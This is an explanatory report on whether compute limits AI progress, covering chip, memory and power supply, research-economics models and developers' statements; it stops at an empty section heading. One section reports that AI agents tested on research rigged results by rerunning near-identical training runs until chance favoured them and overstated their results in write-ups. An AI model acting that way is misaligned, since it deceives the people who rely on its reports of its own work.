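# Compute as the main limit on AI development, and when power, manufacturing, data or adoption could replace it

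## What compute is and how one input comes to limit the rest

Compute is the computing work available for artificial intelligence (AI). A company's or country's supply depends on how many suitable chips it can use, how fast each chip calculates and moves data, and whether there are data centers with enough electricity to run them. AI developers spend more on compute than on anything else. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists.

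Many analysts hold that the supply of advanced chips now sets the pace of AI progress, and that the United States leads China mainly because it has far more of them. They reason that when several inputs have to work together, the scarcest one limits total output. If that input is chips today, it could later be electricity, training data, the readiness of firms and governments to use AI, or the factories and robots that AI would need to act on the physical world.

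### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, with rules for combining them with the user's input. To produce an answer, a computer does many billions of multiplications and additions with those numbers. AI chips suit this work far better than ordinary processors because they do a narrow range of arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from chips for video games), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series.

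Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and they rate chips in FLOP per second. According to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's rate, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. That leaves little room for further speedups from using fewer bits.

A chip's value depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, because the chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply anything. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design the chip reads all 70 gigabytes for each token. If its memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second, it can give a single user at most 50 tokens a second, however fast it multiplies. Operators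 partly get around this limit by answering many users with each pass through the memory. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and packaged beside the processor. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, links the growing scarcity of HBM to the growing share of chips that run finished models.

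### From chips to working capacity

To use an AI chip, an operator has to mount it in a server, connect it to thousands of others, power it and keep it cool. Nvidia's standard rack, or cabinet, for its Blackwell generation of chips holds 72 GPUs and is a little over two metres tall. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, reports that it draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data centre for other purposes commonly draws about 10. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips and carry the heat outdoors. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50% to the power the computers need. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle, cost $32 billion to build and equip, and take around two years to build.

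Money buys all the other inputs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information, which reports that figure, describes capital rather than compute as the emerging bottleneck. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from a case study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. The two views can be reconciled. The Information was introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which build computing capacity to rent out, and such a firm may well run out of credit before it runs out of chips to buy. For the industry as a whole, money helps only where a supplier has something left to sell. CNAS reports that long contracts tie up so much memory and chip production that extra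 capacity is often unavailable at any price.

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers divide their compute among three uses: training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model by working through examples or tasks and adjusting the model's parameters a little each time to improve its outputs. Inference runs a finished model on new input, with the parameters fixed. Experiments cover everything a developer tries while developing a model, such as running small trials, generating artificial training data, and building whole models that it never releases.

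The cost of a training run follows from its size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that comes down to this:

chip-hours = FLOP in the run ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. At 30% utilisation, an illustrative run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips rated at 989 trillion operations a second needs about 94 million chip-hours. That would take 39 days on 100,000 chips and cost $187 million at $2 per chip-hour.

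Runs like that get the attention, but they take a small part of the development budget. Denain and Wu compared an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending with figures that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The sample is only three companies, and the estimates depend on assumed prices and utilisation, but moderate errors would still leave all three shares below half. A shortage of compute can therefore slow a developer without shrinking its biggest run, because its researchers test fewer ideas.

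Inference competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half inference and half research and development. The boundary between training and inference is blurred because reinforcement learning, one stage of training, has the model attempt tasks and then adjusts its parameters according to the results. Making those attempts is itself inference. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that the company's "most intense internal conversations" were about how to allocate compute.

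### Counting unlike chips

A developer may run two or three generations of Nvidia chips alongside chips from Google or Amazon, so the number of chips is a poor measure of its computing power. Analysts therefore convert the chips into a common unit, usually the H100 equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66. Epoch AI gives 0.26 for the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, but warns that the public evidence is uncertain. Some analysts use a later Nvidia chip, the B300, as the unit (B300e), which gives smaller numbers for the same stock of chips.

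The conversion ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. An index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 gives a clearer idea of how much this matters, because it also counts memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of its research, reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The ratio of two countries' H100e is therefore a fair first measure of their relative compute, but a rougher measure of how much work they can do with it. Counts of chips sold also include some that are not yet in use, since the delay between sale and use is between six weeks and six months in Epoch AI's model.

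### The smallest input sets the total

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that more of any other input adds little. For a stock of identical chips the relation is:

running chips = the smallest of (chips delivered, chips the power supply can run, chips the buildings can hold)

Suppose a company has one million chips, buildings with room for all of them, and 1 gigawatt of power. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, running them all takes 1.5 gigawatts. The company can therefore run only about 667,000 chips, and a third sit idle. Buying another chip would add no usable compute, while another megawatt would switch on 667 chips. Power remains the limit until the company adds 500 megawatts and every chip is running. After that, extra power is useful only if the company gets more chips. If the buildings held only 800,000 chips, extra power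 would stop helping at 1.2 gigawatts, and the company would need more floor space.

The 1.5 kilowatts is a round number close to Epoch AI's estimate for an H100. Epoch AI uses 1,453 watts for an H100 with its share of the surrounding computer equipment, before cooling, and 2,090 watts for a GB200. The formula is a simplification because chips differ in how much compute they provide per watt. A gigawatt of computer power runs about 688,000 H100s or 478,000 GB200s, but the GB200s amount to 1.21 million H100e, about three-quarters more compute. A company short of power can therefore still gain compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, though not by buying chips of the same efficiency.

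The input that limits compute is the one in shortest supply, which may not be the slowest-growing one. A Stanford course page lists growth of 15% a year for energy capacity and 45% for chip production, and it marks energy as the current bottleneck, on the principle that usable compute grows only as fast as its weakest link. But identifying the current bottleneck also requires knowing how much of each input is available. If a region has one million chips and enough power for two million, and both grow at those rates, chips remain the limit for about three years.

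### Why the limit moves

Inputs take different amounts of time to build. A new chip plant takes two to four years and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. When demand jumps, the input with the least spare capacity runs short first. Investment relieves that shortage as quickly as the input can be built, and then another input becomes the limit. In February 2026, as the bottleneck was moving from power back to chips, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "goes back and forth".

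Expectations can make the swings wider. CNAS points out that a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, because it could not run them, and chipmakers who see weaker orders have less reason to expand. If the power then arrives sooner than expected, there are too few chips to use it, and new chip plants are years away. Companies can also face different limits at the same time, depending on what they have already bought. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI's executives named chips.

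### Three questions about what limits AI

"What limits AI?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The best model is limited by the compute a single developer can put into experiments and training, and by that developer's data and research ideas. The world's total compute matters less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and four other leading American developers together had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the world stock at about that time at roughly 15 million, and a later Epoch AI estimate puts it at about 20 million. OpenAI therefore had around a tenth of the world stock, and the five developers together had 30% to 40%. A country with a modest total could still train a strong model if it concentrated its chips in one place.

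The amount of AI work done depends on inference capacity across all users. A country with a fifth of another's inference capacity can do about a fifth as much work, even if its model is just as good. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Customers notice this when they hit usage limits. According to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, ten times the use costs the provider about ten times as much. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee therefore has to cap its heaviest users at some point.

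The broadest question is what limits the power a country gains from AI. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil because both are scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to economies and armies. It adds that compute may in time convert directly into many forms of mental labour, which would give the country with the most compute a large advantage almost automatically. But the comparison leaves out the means of using the resource. Oil helped the Allies in the Second World War because they had ships, tanks and aircraft that ran on it. Similarly, AI work adds to a country's power only when firms, ministries and armed forces use it, and if the result is a physical object, someone has to make it.

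Chip manufacturing and manufacturing in general limit different things. Chip output limits how much compute exists. The industry is highly specialised: a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The manufacture of vehicles, machine tools, drones and robots limits what a country can do in the physical world with the AI it has. Strength in one kind of manufacturing does not carry over to the other. China, for example, has the world's largest manufacturing sector but is still short of advanced chips.

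## The case that compute limits AI progress, and the evidence against it

The argument that compute sets the pace of AI progress rests on three claims: larger training runs produce better models, researchers have to test new methods in experiments that use a lot of compute, and serving users brings in money for more chips. This revenue helps explain why developers with plenty of compute tend to acquire more.

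### Training, experiments and revenue

The link between training compute and model quality is the best measured part of the argument. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how a model's score rises with the natural logarithm of its training compute. The estimated slope is about 6.5, so ten times the compute adds roughly 15 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The relationship has stayed close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, so each further gain of 15 points takes another tenfold increase in compute. Developers have so far achieved such increases by multiplying training compute by four to five each year since 2010.

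Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs for a given result. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a reduction by a factor of 1.5 each year to a factor of ten. Chips remain important because methods spread between developers much more easily than chips do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that companies learn each other's methods by reading papers, using rival models and hiring rival staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that when a new method helps everyone equally, a developer with ten times a rival's compute keeps its tenfold advantage. A developer with few chips catches up only if its new methods help it much more than they help competitors with more chips.

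Some methods may also need large amounts of compute before they pay off. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, found that pretraining methods (those for the first and main phase of training) improved about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. An extreme version of this pattern would be:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

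In this formula, once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. A less restrictive explanation for the same pattern is that researchers who expect more chips every year look for methods that suit more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

Denain and Wu's comparison of three developers showed that most development compute already goes to experiments, so a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model an extreme version of this idea, in which labour, human or artificial, does not constrain the search for better algorithms at all. They forecast AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In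 their data, compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, and in their model slower growth in compute leads directly to slower growth in time horizon. The forecast shows what follows if compute is the bottleneck, but does not test whether it is.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US output. Revenue from users pays for part of the industry's expansion, and better models bring in more users. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers finance most of their spending from outside investment, so for now this cycle depends more on investors' expectations than on customers' payments. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, adds that American developers' revenue lets them pay higher salaries, and that access to compute is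 itself a reason for Chinese researchers to move to the United States.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

It is unclear how much faster a company's research would go if it employed ten times as many researchers, or ran thousands of AI systems as researchers, without adding chips for experiments. The extra researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones sooner. But the company would still have to test each idea eventually, and if it had a thousand good ideas and only enough chips to test ten, another thousand would help little.

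Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the company to use 2% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas case.

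The value of σ matters a great deal when only one input grows. The table applies the formula, with both inputs weighted equally, to a company that gets 1,000 times more research labour but no more compute.

| Elasticity σ | How the inputs relate | Research effort, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements: labour adds nothing without matching compute | 1 × |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 × |
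| 1 | Borderline (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 × |
| 2 | Substitutes | 266 × |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) is below one, adding researchers while compute stays fixed can raise research effort only up to a limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, that limit is twice the starting level. If σ is above one, there is no limit, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments.

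Much of the interest in σ comes from the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, become better at research as a result, and so keep accelerating progress without new chips. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below one, such an explosion requires every improvement to make the next one easier to find. They consider that fairly implausible, since a human research team of constant size would then produce an explosion too. If σ is above one, an explosion can happen even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the returns to extra research effort are high enough.

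### What the spending of four developers reveals

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, compute prices from the cost of renting chips, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job adverts and salary websites. Then they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

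When compute was measured in FLOP, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), suggesting that compute and labour are strong substitutes. When compute was measured in frontier experiments, meaning the number of times a company's research compute could repeat a training run as large as its current ones, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would make researchers and frontier experiments perfect complements.

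The answers conflict because, relative to wages, the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. As FLOPs became much cheaper, companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could do the work of researchers. But frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than FLOPs got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not manage without it.

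Which of the two is right depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed reduction of this kind doesn't change their estimate of σ. To escape the bottleneck, AI systems doing research would have to become steadily better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests.

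The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about nine times as much of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments as to final training runs. A wrong ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio had changed over the decade. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier-experiment regression, so its very close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

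The estimate based on FLOP depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which compute eventually blocks progress. The frontier-experiment estimate stayed near zero or below it in every check. The evidence therefore leans towards labour and compute being complements, though this relies on the measure with less reliable data. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

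### Would progress keep accelerating without more chips?

Cunningham and colleagues also try a route that does not require knowing σ. They ask whether AI progress has reached a self-sustaining acceleration, in which it speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. In their simplest calibration, that happens when:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

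The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation sets the return at 1. It also assumes that a more efficient algorithm is worth the same as more training compute, so it uses the slope of 6.5 described above for how much better algorithms raise capability. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

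The calculation starts with a spring 2026 survey in which Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then roughly 0.56. On these numbers, software progress would gradually slow if developers stopped adding chips and people.

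The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and research speeds up by less than the engineers do because labour is only one of its inputs. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence includes an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, and keeping everything else the same, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed.

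The benefit from each new model is also probably growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips as experiments, so a company that replaces staff with them has less compute left for testing ideas.

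Theorists have not yet brought all of this together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models in detail how AI could take over the work of human researchers, but by design it omits the possibility that training or experimental compute limits progress.

### Two estimates of how strongly inputs affect speed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how strongly compute limits AI progress. In its model, if AI systems multiplied a company's research talent by 1,000, each one as productive as the best human researchers, while compute stayed constant, progress would speed up only 25 times. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates the effect of having more compute. It assumes that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart with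 equally capable models, and suggests that the American developer's research might go about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

A rough way to compare the two is to suppose that speed equals the input raised to some fixed power. Neither publication states its result like this, so the exponents below are back-calculations from the published figures:

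- AI Futures Project: ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47
- Forethought: ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.5

An exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the input doubles the speed. The similar exponents don't confirm each other, because the two estimates assume different things about how research works. The AI Futures Project increases the number of researchers and holds compute fixed. Parrack increases compute, which is used to run both artificial researchers and their experiments. If increasing both gives an exponent of 0.5, increasing researchers alone should give a clearly lower one, unless experiments hardly matter or human researchers still do most of the work.

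The AI Futures Project uses its result to dismiss the possibility that China could make up for fewer chips with two to four times as much talent, arguing that such an advantage is negligible next to a factor of 1,000. But with an exponent of 0.47, four times the talent makes research 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack expects from the American compute advantage. The effect would be even larger if compute becomes a tighter constraint as labour grows, because the first few doublings of talent would then help most. The model is a reason to doubt that large numbers of AI researchers would speed up progress in proportion to their numbers, but it doesn't justify ignoring a fourfold difference in talent, if such a difference existed. The AI Futures Project has other grounds for doubting that it would, including America's ability to recruit researchers from all over the world.

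Company budgets also suggest that compute contributes more than labour to AI research, though labour still matters. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. For a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Labour's share of one seventh would therefore mean that doubling the staff adds about 10% to research effort. This understates the value of researchers, because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, in which case doubling the number of researchers would add about 26%.

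Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their compute to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64%, so the cap would remove about three-quarters of its research compute. The delay is modest for so deep a cut, although a year is a long time in a fast-moving field. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, and they published it through the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent support for the 25-fold figure.

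### Many past innovations needed little hardware

A good deal of historical evidence suggests that researchers can improve algorithms without owning huge computing clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

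Some of the innovations took very little computation to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all the comparison models in the 2017 paper. A single H100 running at 30% of its rated speed could do that in about a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many processors, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

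Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various compute limits. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on total operations equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

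However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, while performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would then be far more restrictive than the historical record suggests.

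Barnett also counted only the compute for experiments described in published papers, which leaves out much of the total, including failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests that showed it still worked in larger models. The catalogue covers only pretraining, and omits whatever Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have developed but not published. It gives each innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. However, a cap might block fewer innovations than the count suggests, because researchers with few chips would probably use them sparingly, stop unpromising experiments early and look for methods that suit small systems.

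The catalogue does show that a small team can invent something important on modest hardware. This is compatible with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved faster at large scale, because an idea that takes little compute to discover may still be most useful to the developer who can apply it in the largest training run.

### Agents with enough compute that still fell short

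If compute were the only thing missing, a capable AI system with plenty of it should produce useful research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a method for the later stages of training. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on this technique or had internet access.

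On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved only 15%, which seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

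Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the human method. Claude Fable 5.1 began to do the same but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

The limit on this task in autumn 2026 was therefore the quality of the research labour. This is evidence against the view that compute is the only scarce input, and against any forecast that assumes AI developers already have an almost unlimited supply of excellent artificial researchers. But the test used one target method and a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how much better the agents would have done with ten times the compute. The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was also not large by industry standards, since eight chips could supply it in about 16 days.

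### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

A leading developer can see how much compute, staff and AI assistance went into a new model, while outsiders have to guess. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name that Google released in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), an article on the news site Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate until Argon, which scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the extra gain to more compute and more organisational investment.

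This supports the case for compute, and neither Barnett's catalogue nor Epoch AI's test can contradict it, because it concerns a complete frontier model rather than a single method. A company with one of the largest stocks of chips in the world still found that adding more helped. But the account covers only one model and was given after the fact. Compute and organisational investment also rose together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, and the organisational investment may well have included more or better-directed researchers.

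In late November, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the four Gemini 4 models (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). These systems now help to design models, adjust training settings, produce training data and find faults. The October and November statements may both be accurate. They cover different sets of models, and AI can make a real contribution to research without speeding up the whole process, particularly if testing its ideas has to wait for chips. To work out how much compute and AI systems each contributed, one would need to know how much research compute Google DeepMind added before each release and which successful changes came from those systems.

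## How AI chips are made and why supply rises slowly

A few companies control the hardest steps in the supply chain for compute. In May 2026 CNAS concluded that this supply chain had become the main limit on new compute. Electricity for data centres had been the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 processor and memory makers could not fill all their orders, and the new plants they need take years to build.

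### From silicon wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines use light to print circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and the maker then cuts it into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. Nvidia, Google and AMD design these logic dies but leave the manufacturing to TSMC, which produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The work takes place in clean rooms, which are cleaner than an operating theatre because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC names each generation of its process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer and denser circuits. Capacity is especially tight on its 3 nm lines because they make Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7. A data centre's ordinary processors and networking chips also come from logic wafers, so they compete with AI chips for manufacturing capacity.

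High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different plants. Its layers are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and the main producers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. The wafer space used for the 141 gigabytes in one Nvidia H200 could therefore have made about 420 to 560 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 35 to 47 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Each new generation of AI chips also carries more HBM than the last. Memory makers used to meet rising demand partly by fitting more memory on each wafer, but that progress has stalled over the past decade, so they now need more plants.

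The next step, packaging, joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a single base. Nearly every major AI chip goes through TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Packaging held back AI chip production in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists it together with HBM as the bottleneck in 2025, when logic dies were still easier to get. TSMC has since added a lot of packaging capacity. In early 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described that capacity as "tight but easing", although a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

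Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble servers from the packaged chips, ordinary processors, standard memory, storage and networking equipment. They can expand faster than a chip plant, but they cannot ship a server until they have every part. Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it cannot get new servers fast enough. CNAS expects ordinary processors to run short as well, since AI agents rely on them for tasks such as browsing the web.

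| Step | Who controls it | Condition in 2026 | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Very tight, especially at 3 nm | Two to four years, sometimes longer |
| HBM | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Very tight | Several years |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Tight but easing | Shorter: TSMC has expanded greatly since 2023 |
| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers | Depends on the supply of parts | Shorter, since assembly needs no chipmaking clean room |

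### The shortage of 2026

In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity. Since late 2025 it has used nearly all of it, and at times more than 100%, by running machines beyond their planned output and postponing maintenance. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, reportedly asked for more capacity and did not get it. Customers have booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, as well as the entire output of a fourth Arizona plant that was not yet under construction by the spring.

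AI companies had put off this problem by outbidding other buyers. Smartphone makers used to buy far more advanced wafers than AI companies did, so AI chip production could grow several times over without many new plants. AI companies could also get more memory this way until AI made up most of the demand for DRAM. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and that the price of NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, rose by more than 300%. Analysts expected the memory shortage to shrink the 2026 PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13%.

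Much of the case that chips had replaced power as the main limit rests on statements by executives. CNAS collected 16 of them, made between October 2025 and April 2026, but in many the executive says only that the company wants more compute than it can get, which would also be true if power were the limit. The executives who named a cause did not all name the same one. Wei said in January that the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in March that it was memory. Microsoft had still been naming energy a few months earlier. These answers can all be correct, since each company had already bought different things.

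Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that if Anthropic and OpenAI had twice the compute, their revenue would quadruple, but his company profits from selling them chips. Nvidia's use of its own manufacturing allocation is better evidence that supply is short. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules was holding up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved that capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had firm orders from American companies. If TSMC had had spare capacity, Nvidia would not have had to choose between the two products.

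Users also noticed the shortage. Scientific American reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant, Codex, each week rose to four million.

### Why chipmakers did not build sooner

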